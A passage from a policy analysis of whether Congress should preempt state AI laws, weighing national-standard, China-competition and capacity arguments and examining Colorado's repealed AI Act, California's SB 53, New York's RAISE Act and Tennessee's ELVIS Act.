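The signers also object that a few states could set "de facto national standards". A developer that sells one model nationwide has to train it to satisfy the strictest large state. Thierer concludes that the "laboratories" ideal fails when one or two states effectively regulate the whole country. He cites Dan Burk, a law professor who argued in 1997 that online services would have to follow the strictest state's rules, so no state could experiment with lighter ones. If Ohio left model training unregulated but its developers had to obey California anyway, Ohio could not test its approach, and its voters could not vote out the California legislators responsible.

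The best objection to NCSL's reliance on Justice Brandeis is spillover, when one state's rules affect the rest of the country, because Brandeis wanted state experiments to pose no risk to other states. This objection is in tension with the patchwork argument. If every company follows California's rules everywhere, there is one standard in practice, and the complaint is that it is too strict or that the wrong people chose it. Companies face a patchwork mainly with products they can adapt state by state, such as hiring software, while spillover is mainly a problem with products they can't adapt cheaply, such as large models.

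Rubenstein makes a legal reply in *Federalism & Algorithms*, arguing that "nothing in the Constitution requires regulatory efficiency" and that states may regulate until Congress does. That answers the claim that states are overstepping their powers, but it does not show that Congress should let them continue.

In a more practical reply, Fu and Phillips-Robins argue that Congress has good reason to override an outlier state when its rule is flawed and likely to become the national standard. In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food, and about half the states were considering similar measures. Less than a month after Vermont's law took effect, President Obama signed a weaker federal standard that overrode it. In September 2025 Fu and Phillips-Robins judged that no state AI law yet met their conditions.

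California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on catastrophic risks from advanced models. According to Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, their transparency requirements are substantially identical, and the Great American AI Act repeats some of California's almost word for word. Large states did set a standard for the country, as the critics feared, but members of Congress from both parties then adopted much of it, which is close to what NCSL hopes will happen when states experiment. The next such law may be harsher. New York's bill, as it stood in September 2025, would have barred developers from releasing models that posed "unreasonable" risks.

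A state's weak rules can also affect other states. If Ohio let a developer release a model that helped people attack power grids, the damage would extend beyond Ohio. This is a reason for Congress to set a federal minimum, but not to stop states from going further.

### National security and competition with China

The signers contend that fragmentation threatens national security and puts the United States behind its competitors. Thierer calls a patchwork "shooting ourselves in the foot" at the start of a race with China. He credits American leadership in computing to the light national policy that Congress and the Clinton administration chose for the internet in the 1990s. He also argues that AI systems become more useful as more people use them, so barriers between states would make them less useful.

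Neither Thierer nor the signers give an example of a state law that has slowed an American developer in competition with a Chinese one. The argument is plausible for rules that would delay the training or release of advanced models. It is very weak for most other state laws, such as those requiring notices to job applicants, because they have little bearing on competition with China.

National rules could also be slower or stricter than state ones. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that critics accuse two national regulators, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration, of holding back innovation. Bullock describes an AI case from 12 June 2026, when the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing it from the public. This was a far heavier intervention than the transparency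 duties the states had imposed. Bullock concludes that Congress urgently needs to pass a law with clear powers and procedures for such risks.

### Whether states can judge advanced models

Thierer argues that state officials lack both the technical expertise to regulate advanced models and the classified intelligence that can be relevant to the models' safety. He would give the job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates models.

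Bullock opposes broad preemption but largely agrees with Thierer about capacity. He gives the example of Illinois, where the law requires audits of the largest developers. But the developers choose and pay their auditors, and the law gives no state agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Bullock expects auditors to compete for customers by being lenient. He adds that Elon Musk's company xAI can comply in California by publishing a safety framework with only a cursory description of its practices. A federal agency with power to set minimum standards could demand more.

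But an agency with more capacity may not use it. Bullock notes that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. At the December panel, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, questioned whether existing federal agencies have the expertise and coordination to oversee AI. The capacity argument strongly supports building a federal regulator, and NCSL already wants federal evaluations of advanced models, but it gives little reason to remove state rules before that regulator is working. It is also weak in areas such as housing and insurance, where Fu and Phillips-Robins think states know their markets better.

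### Proposals to divide the work

The draft Great American AI Act would have preempted for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development included training, fine-tuning, and deciding before release whether a model met safety thresholds. The act would not have preempted generally applicable laws or laws on "post-deployment activities".

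That line is harder to apply than it looks. In the hiring example, Ohio's notice to applicants would have survived. But if Indiana required the software to recommend men and women at similar rates, and the company could comply only by retraining its model, Bullock thinks courts would probably have looked at the law's effect as well as its wording and found it preempted. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), in which the Supreme Court held that California could not regulate slaughterhouses by banning the sale of their meat. He thinks the clause would almost certainly have covered parts of a Texas law against AI systems designed to produce child sexual abuse material, and possibly many state laws on chatbots and children.

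According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the draft would not have overridden state laws such as the Illinois one on advanced models. Bullock's broader reading fits the text better, because those laws are largely about how developers assess models before release.

Bullock still considered the draft the best federal framework yet introduced for advanced AI. It would have given CAISI $100 million a year and the power to license auditors and write rules for them. But he judged it "net-negative" as written because of the preemption clause. He was mainly concerned about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when models will be more capable and the risks harder to deny. He would have accepted a one-to-one trade, in which federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reports replaced state rules on the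 same subjects. Bullock had already argued in *AI Federalism* (2025) that Congress could not settle the division of authority all at once.

Supporters could answer that three years is short and that states would get their powers back. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Temporary preemption can also become permanent. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which Thierer cites as a model of national policy, began as a three-year ban on certain state and local taxes. Congress kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016.

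Obernolte and Trahan moved toward Bullock's trade when they introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, independent audits or incident reporting. States could keep laws on the use of AI and laws protecting minors. Their attorneys general could receive the companies' reports and help enforce the federal rules, much as states enforce food labeling. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan changed that restriction to a federal floor on 19 November.

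Three days later the National Governors Association published principles from a council led by two Democratic and two Republican governors. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘Humans must stay in control’* that the governors want the federal government to handle national and international risks as companies develop AI, and states to govern how people and organizations use it. They want federal and state rules to avoid duplication and conflict, and not to favor large companies over small ones. They also urged Congress to be careful about overriding state laws.

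Thierer and Fiefia would divide the work between Congress and the states in roughly the same way, so they agree more than the fight over preemption suggests. They still disagree about which rules belong to each. Thierer treats state-mandated bias audits as regulation of development, which he thinks Congress should preempt, while NCSL regards employment as a field for the states. The governors' principles do not settle whether a state could go beyond a federal rule on development.

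That last question may matter most to industry. Schruers said at the December panel that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective" and that he wants a harmonized national approach. A floor does not guarantee that harmony. Butler proposed that Congress match the strongest protections states have already passed. States would then have less reason to add their own, but companies would have to accept the strictest rules nationwide, which many supporters of preemption want to avoid.

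## What the laws of Colorado, California and Tennessee show

NCSL expects states to correct their bad laws and copy each other's good ones, while its critics expect the largest states to end up regulating the whole country. Colorado, California and Tennessee have each passed an AI law that tests one of these expectations.

NCSL catalogues the three laws in its tracking of state AI legislation but makes little use of them in its case against preemption, which rests mainly on general principles. Tabin, for instance, warned Vermont legislators about the range of state AI laws that the 2025 moratorium would block. Matsui was more specific in her letter against the draft executive order, citing Tennessee's and California's laws as examples of good state work.

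### Colorado's AI Act and the halt to enforcement

In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law on the use of AI in important decisions. Senate Bill 205 covered "high-risk" systems, which play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, housing, health care, insurance and similar matters. Developers of these systems, and companies using them, would have had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful treatment or outcomes that disfavor people because of their race, age, disability or another protected trait. They would also have had to assess risks regularly and publish detailed disclosures, according to Kiowa County Press' *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026). A large Denver employer that ranked applicants with software, for example, would have had to check whether the software put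 older applicants at a disadvantage, not just tell applicants that it was used.

The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the bill with a letter warning about a patchwork of state rules. R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* points out that the letter also asked Congress to preempt them. Soon afterwards Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's main sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, promised to revise the law.

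The revision took two years. In spring 2025 legislators killed a bill to loosen the law. A lobbyist for the labor federation AFL-CIO testified that her side had already given businesses 90 percent of what they wanted, according to The Sum & Substance's *In a surprise move, legislators kill bill to loosen AI regulations*. That August a compromise failed over how liable companies should be when their AI discriminates, as KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025) describes. Legislators agreed only to delay the law's start from February to June 2026. Polis then replaced the task force that the law had created with his own working group, according to IAPP's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency*.

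On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued Weiser in federal court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims, under the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause, and the Due Process and Equal Protection Clauses. xAI argued that the law would force developers to promote Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice. It also objected to an exemption for discrimination intended to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

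The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. It argued that companies would have to adjust their systems until results for different groups matched, and that this would be discrimination. The court admitted the department because federal law lets the United States join important equal protection cases. The department's argument was about race and sex, not the burden on interstate commerce that President Trump's order had mentioned. The same objection would apply to an identical federal law, so it is no reason to prefer national rules to state ones.

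Weiser agreed to a pause the day the department joined, and a magistrate judge approved it on 27 April. The order bars the attorney general from investigating or penalizing any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. xAI must file the request within 28 days after the state finishes writing its rules.

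Jung counts this as the task force's first win in his commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation, and writes that the court "fully blocked enforcement". The court did block enforcement, but it did not find the law unconstitutional or likely to be unconstitutional. Both sides had asked for the pause, noting that legislators might soon change the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

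### The narrower replacement

Legislators passed a replacement, Senate Bill 189, on 12 May. The vote was 57–6 in the House and 34–1 in the Senate, The Colorado Sun (2026) reported, and Polis signed the bill two days later. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programs and the impact assessments, as Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* explains.

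The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) still requires the Denver employer to give notice before its software materially influences a hiring decision. If the employer rejects an applicant, it has 30 days to describe in plain language what part the software played. The applicant can then correct inaccurate personal data and ask for a review by a trained person with authority to change the decision. The employer has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

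Discrimination remains illegal under Colorado's older civil rights law, and the act divides fault for it between developers and the companies using their systems. But a rejected applicant cannot sue over a missing notice, because only the attorney general can enforce the notice and review rules. The legislature gave that office $46,190 and less than half of one full-time position for the first year. Until 2030, the office must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* says the act also exempts many of the industries most likely to use such software.

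The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the April order also covers any replacement passed in the 2026 session. By mid-November xAI had not filed its request for an injunction. The state will therefore almost certainly be unable to punish violations for a period after the act takes effect.

### Evidence or pressure

Colorado changed its law before it took effect, so nobody could measure how much discrimination it prevented or what it cost. Legislators had to rely on predictions. Some were reasonable, such as the worry that a broad definition of AI would catch ordinary business software. Others were hard to check, such as the warning that technology companies would leave the state. Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado's restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium* cites a first-year cost estimate of about $20,000 per company, but that estimate was for a California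 rule on larger businesses.

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complains that the state has still not published a quantitative analysis of what its rules for the replacement law would cost, and asks for at least a year to comply.

Rodriguez blamed the change on pressure from technology companies, which he told a Senate committee had spent "massive amounts of money", and on the Trump administration's opposition. The timing suggests that industry and the governor shaped the new text more than the lawsuit did. Polis's working group released its draft in March, before xAI sued, and the bill introduced in May was almost identical, except that it gave companies less opportunity to fix violations without penalty. The lawsuit still mattered, because once Weiser had agreed not to enforce the old law, its defenders had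 little to gain by blocking the new one.

Federal pressure may also have contributed to the repeal of Colorado's law, which Trump's December 2025 order had singled out. The criticism continued after the repeal, and in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, Sequeira (2026) reported in July that a new federal proposal still cited the law.

Supporters of preemption can fairly say that Colorado created two years of uncertainty over a law that it then abandoned, and that the governor who signed it wanted Congress to take over. NCSL's supporters can reply that Colorado fixed its own problem by a large bipartisan majority before any company had to comply. Weiser had also promised to revise the law, yet he opposed a broad federal moratorium in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*. The episode is good evidence that a state can retreat from a law that alarms industry,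 but it doesn't show that states learn from results, because the law was abandoned before it produced any.

Other states seem to have learned from Colorado's difficulties. Levy (2026) reports in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* that after governors vetoed or derailed broad bills, legislators proposed narrower ones. Connecticut, for example, now requires employers to tell job applicants when they are interacting with AI. This fits the laboratory argument, although legislators probably learned more about what could pass than about what would prevent discrimination. From January 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report each year on enforcement under the new act. Those reports will show how often companies break the rules, but not whether applicants get fairer decisions.

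The replacement has also produced a real patchwork. California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two. Suppose a manager studies a software ranking along with the applications before choosing whom to hire. Colorado's act applies if the ranking affected the choice. California's rules don't apply, because they cover only software that substantially replaces human judgment. California also exempts many small businesses, while Colorado has no exemption based on size. A company can obey both sets of rules, so they would not conflict under NCSL's test, but it has to determine separately which decisions each set covers and write two kinds of notice.

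### California's law on advanced models

In 2024, California legislators passed Senate Bill 1047, which was much stricter than the law the state has now. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut a model down completely. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. A decision under the bill could also have kept a model from users in other states, such as Ohio.

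Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's Senate Bill 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it judged models by their size and cost and ignored how people would use them. But he rejected the idea that California had to wait for Congress, and he asked a group of experts for advice. A year later he signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which relies mostly on disclosure.

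SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths in one incident. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their assessment. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

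SB 53 reaches the whole country mainly because developers publish their safety frameworks on the internet, where people in any state can read them. A developer does not have to train its model differently unless its own framework commits it to doing so. This burdens other states much less than critics feared. SB 1047 would have supported the critics' case far better. Only the governor's veto kept California from enacting that bill, which NCSL's position would have allowed.

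New York nearly adopted a stricter law than California's SB 53. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in June 2025 included a ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December in return for amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Among the remaining differences, New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in its financial regulator. A developer can meet both states' ordinary deadlines by reporting to each within 72 hours, so the difference in deadlines adds little burden.

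Illinois then built on both laws, and Levy reports that its bill passed almost unanimously. The three laws probably converged easily because they require what leading developers already did. Several developers had published safety frameworks voluntarily, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it. But party loyalty can matter as much as a law's quality when a state decides whether to copy it. A similar bill in Utah stalled after the White House sent legislators a one-sentence memo saying it was "categorically opposed".

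The members of Congress who copied parts of SB 53 into the Great American AI Act also wanted to preempt similar state laws. If the act had passed, California would have set much of the national standard and then lost the power to improve its own version for three years. Supporters of preemption can answer that once the states agree so closely, keeping three copies of the same rule has little value. That is a strong argument for a single federal disclosure rule, as long as Congress or an agency can update it quickly.

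California's legislators accepted part of this reasoning. SB 53 bars cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how developers manage catastrophic risk. It also lets developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule that the state has approved.

### Tennessee's law on imitated voices

Tennessee enacted the Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security (ELVIS) Act in March 2024. Music is one of the state's biggest industries, and software could by then imitate well-known singers convincingly. The act replaced a 1984 law and gave people a property right in their voices, according to Inside Global Tech's *Tennessee Enacts Legislation to Protect Musicians from AI-Generated Voice Impersonations* (2024). *First-of-Its-Kind AI Law Addresses Deep Fakes and Voice Clones* (Bailey, Pinkins and Pratt, 2024) explains that the right covers simulations as well as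 recordings. Violators can be sued and charged with a misdemeanor, which carries up to 11 months and 29 days in jail.

The act also applies to companies that provide the tools, as Levi, Dreyer and colleagues point out in *Tennessee Law Addresses Proliferation of Deepfakes* (2024). If someone released a new song in an imitation of Dolly Parton's voice without her permission, she could sue that person and the maker of an app designed mainly for such imitations. The act exempts fair uses only as far as the First Amendment protects them. Legislators passed the bill unanimously, according to JD Supra's *The King Is Dead, Long Live the King*.

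The idea behind Tennessee's ELVIS Act was less new than some of its supporters suggest. In 1988 a federal appeals court ruled that Bette Midler could sue Ford under California law for using a singer who imitated her in an advertisement, though the ruling gave less help to artists whose imitators release new songs. New York passed a law on digital replicas of dead performers in 2020. Fowler and Fowler (2025) nonetheless write, in *Why Tennessee's ELVIS Act Is the King of Artificial Intelligence Protections*, that existing law lets anyone imitate a famous artist's voice without legal consequences.

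Other states soon followed Tennessee. Route Fifty's *States move to protect recording artists from AI-generated likenesses* (2024) reported that several were considering similar bills by August 2024. Illinois extended its publicity law to digital replicas that month. In September California passed two laws suited to its film industry. One voids contract terms that let a studio replace a performer's work with a digital replica, if the terms don't describe the uses clearly and the performer had no lawyer or union to negotiate them. The other requires consent from a dead performer's estate for many uses of a replica. These laws fit the laboratory idea because each state wrote its own solution to a shared problem. But California would probably have acted without Tennessee's example, because digital replicas had been a major issue in the 2023 Hollywood actors' strike.

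Courts have barely tested the ELVIS Act, and no leading decision explains when a general voice tool becomes one designed mainly for unauthorized imitation. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York let two voice actors pursue claims under the state's older civil rights and consumer protection laws against Lovo, a company they accused of selling AI copies of their voices. The ruling supports a common argument for preemption, that general laws already cover many harms from AI, although the laws in this case were state laws.

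The NO FAKES bill, which has not become law, would create a national right over digital replicas of a person's voice and likeness. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and three colleagues from both parties published a draft in October 2023, before the ELVIS Act existed, so Congress did not simply take the idea from Tennessee. The April 2025 version would preempt many state claims over replicas in creative works but exempt laws that existed on 2 January 2025. Tennessee could therefore keep the ELVIS Act, but Ohio would have little room to write its own.

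Blackburn wanted to protect the ELVIS Act when the Senate considered the AI moratorium in June 2025. The act might have survived the moratorium, which exempted technology-neutral laws, because it also covers technology other than algorithms and software. She and Senator Cruz agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on children's online safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. But a law would have lost the exemption if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn withdrew her support within about a day, saying the deal could still let technology companies exploit children and artists. She then sponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium.

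She objected to a ban that came before federal protections, but she was willing to accept preemption later. In March 2026 she released a draft of a national AI law that would override conflicting state laws. According to Jung, her explicit goal was "to solve the patchwork of state laws".
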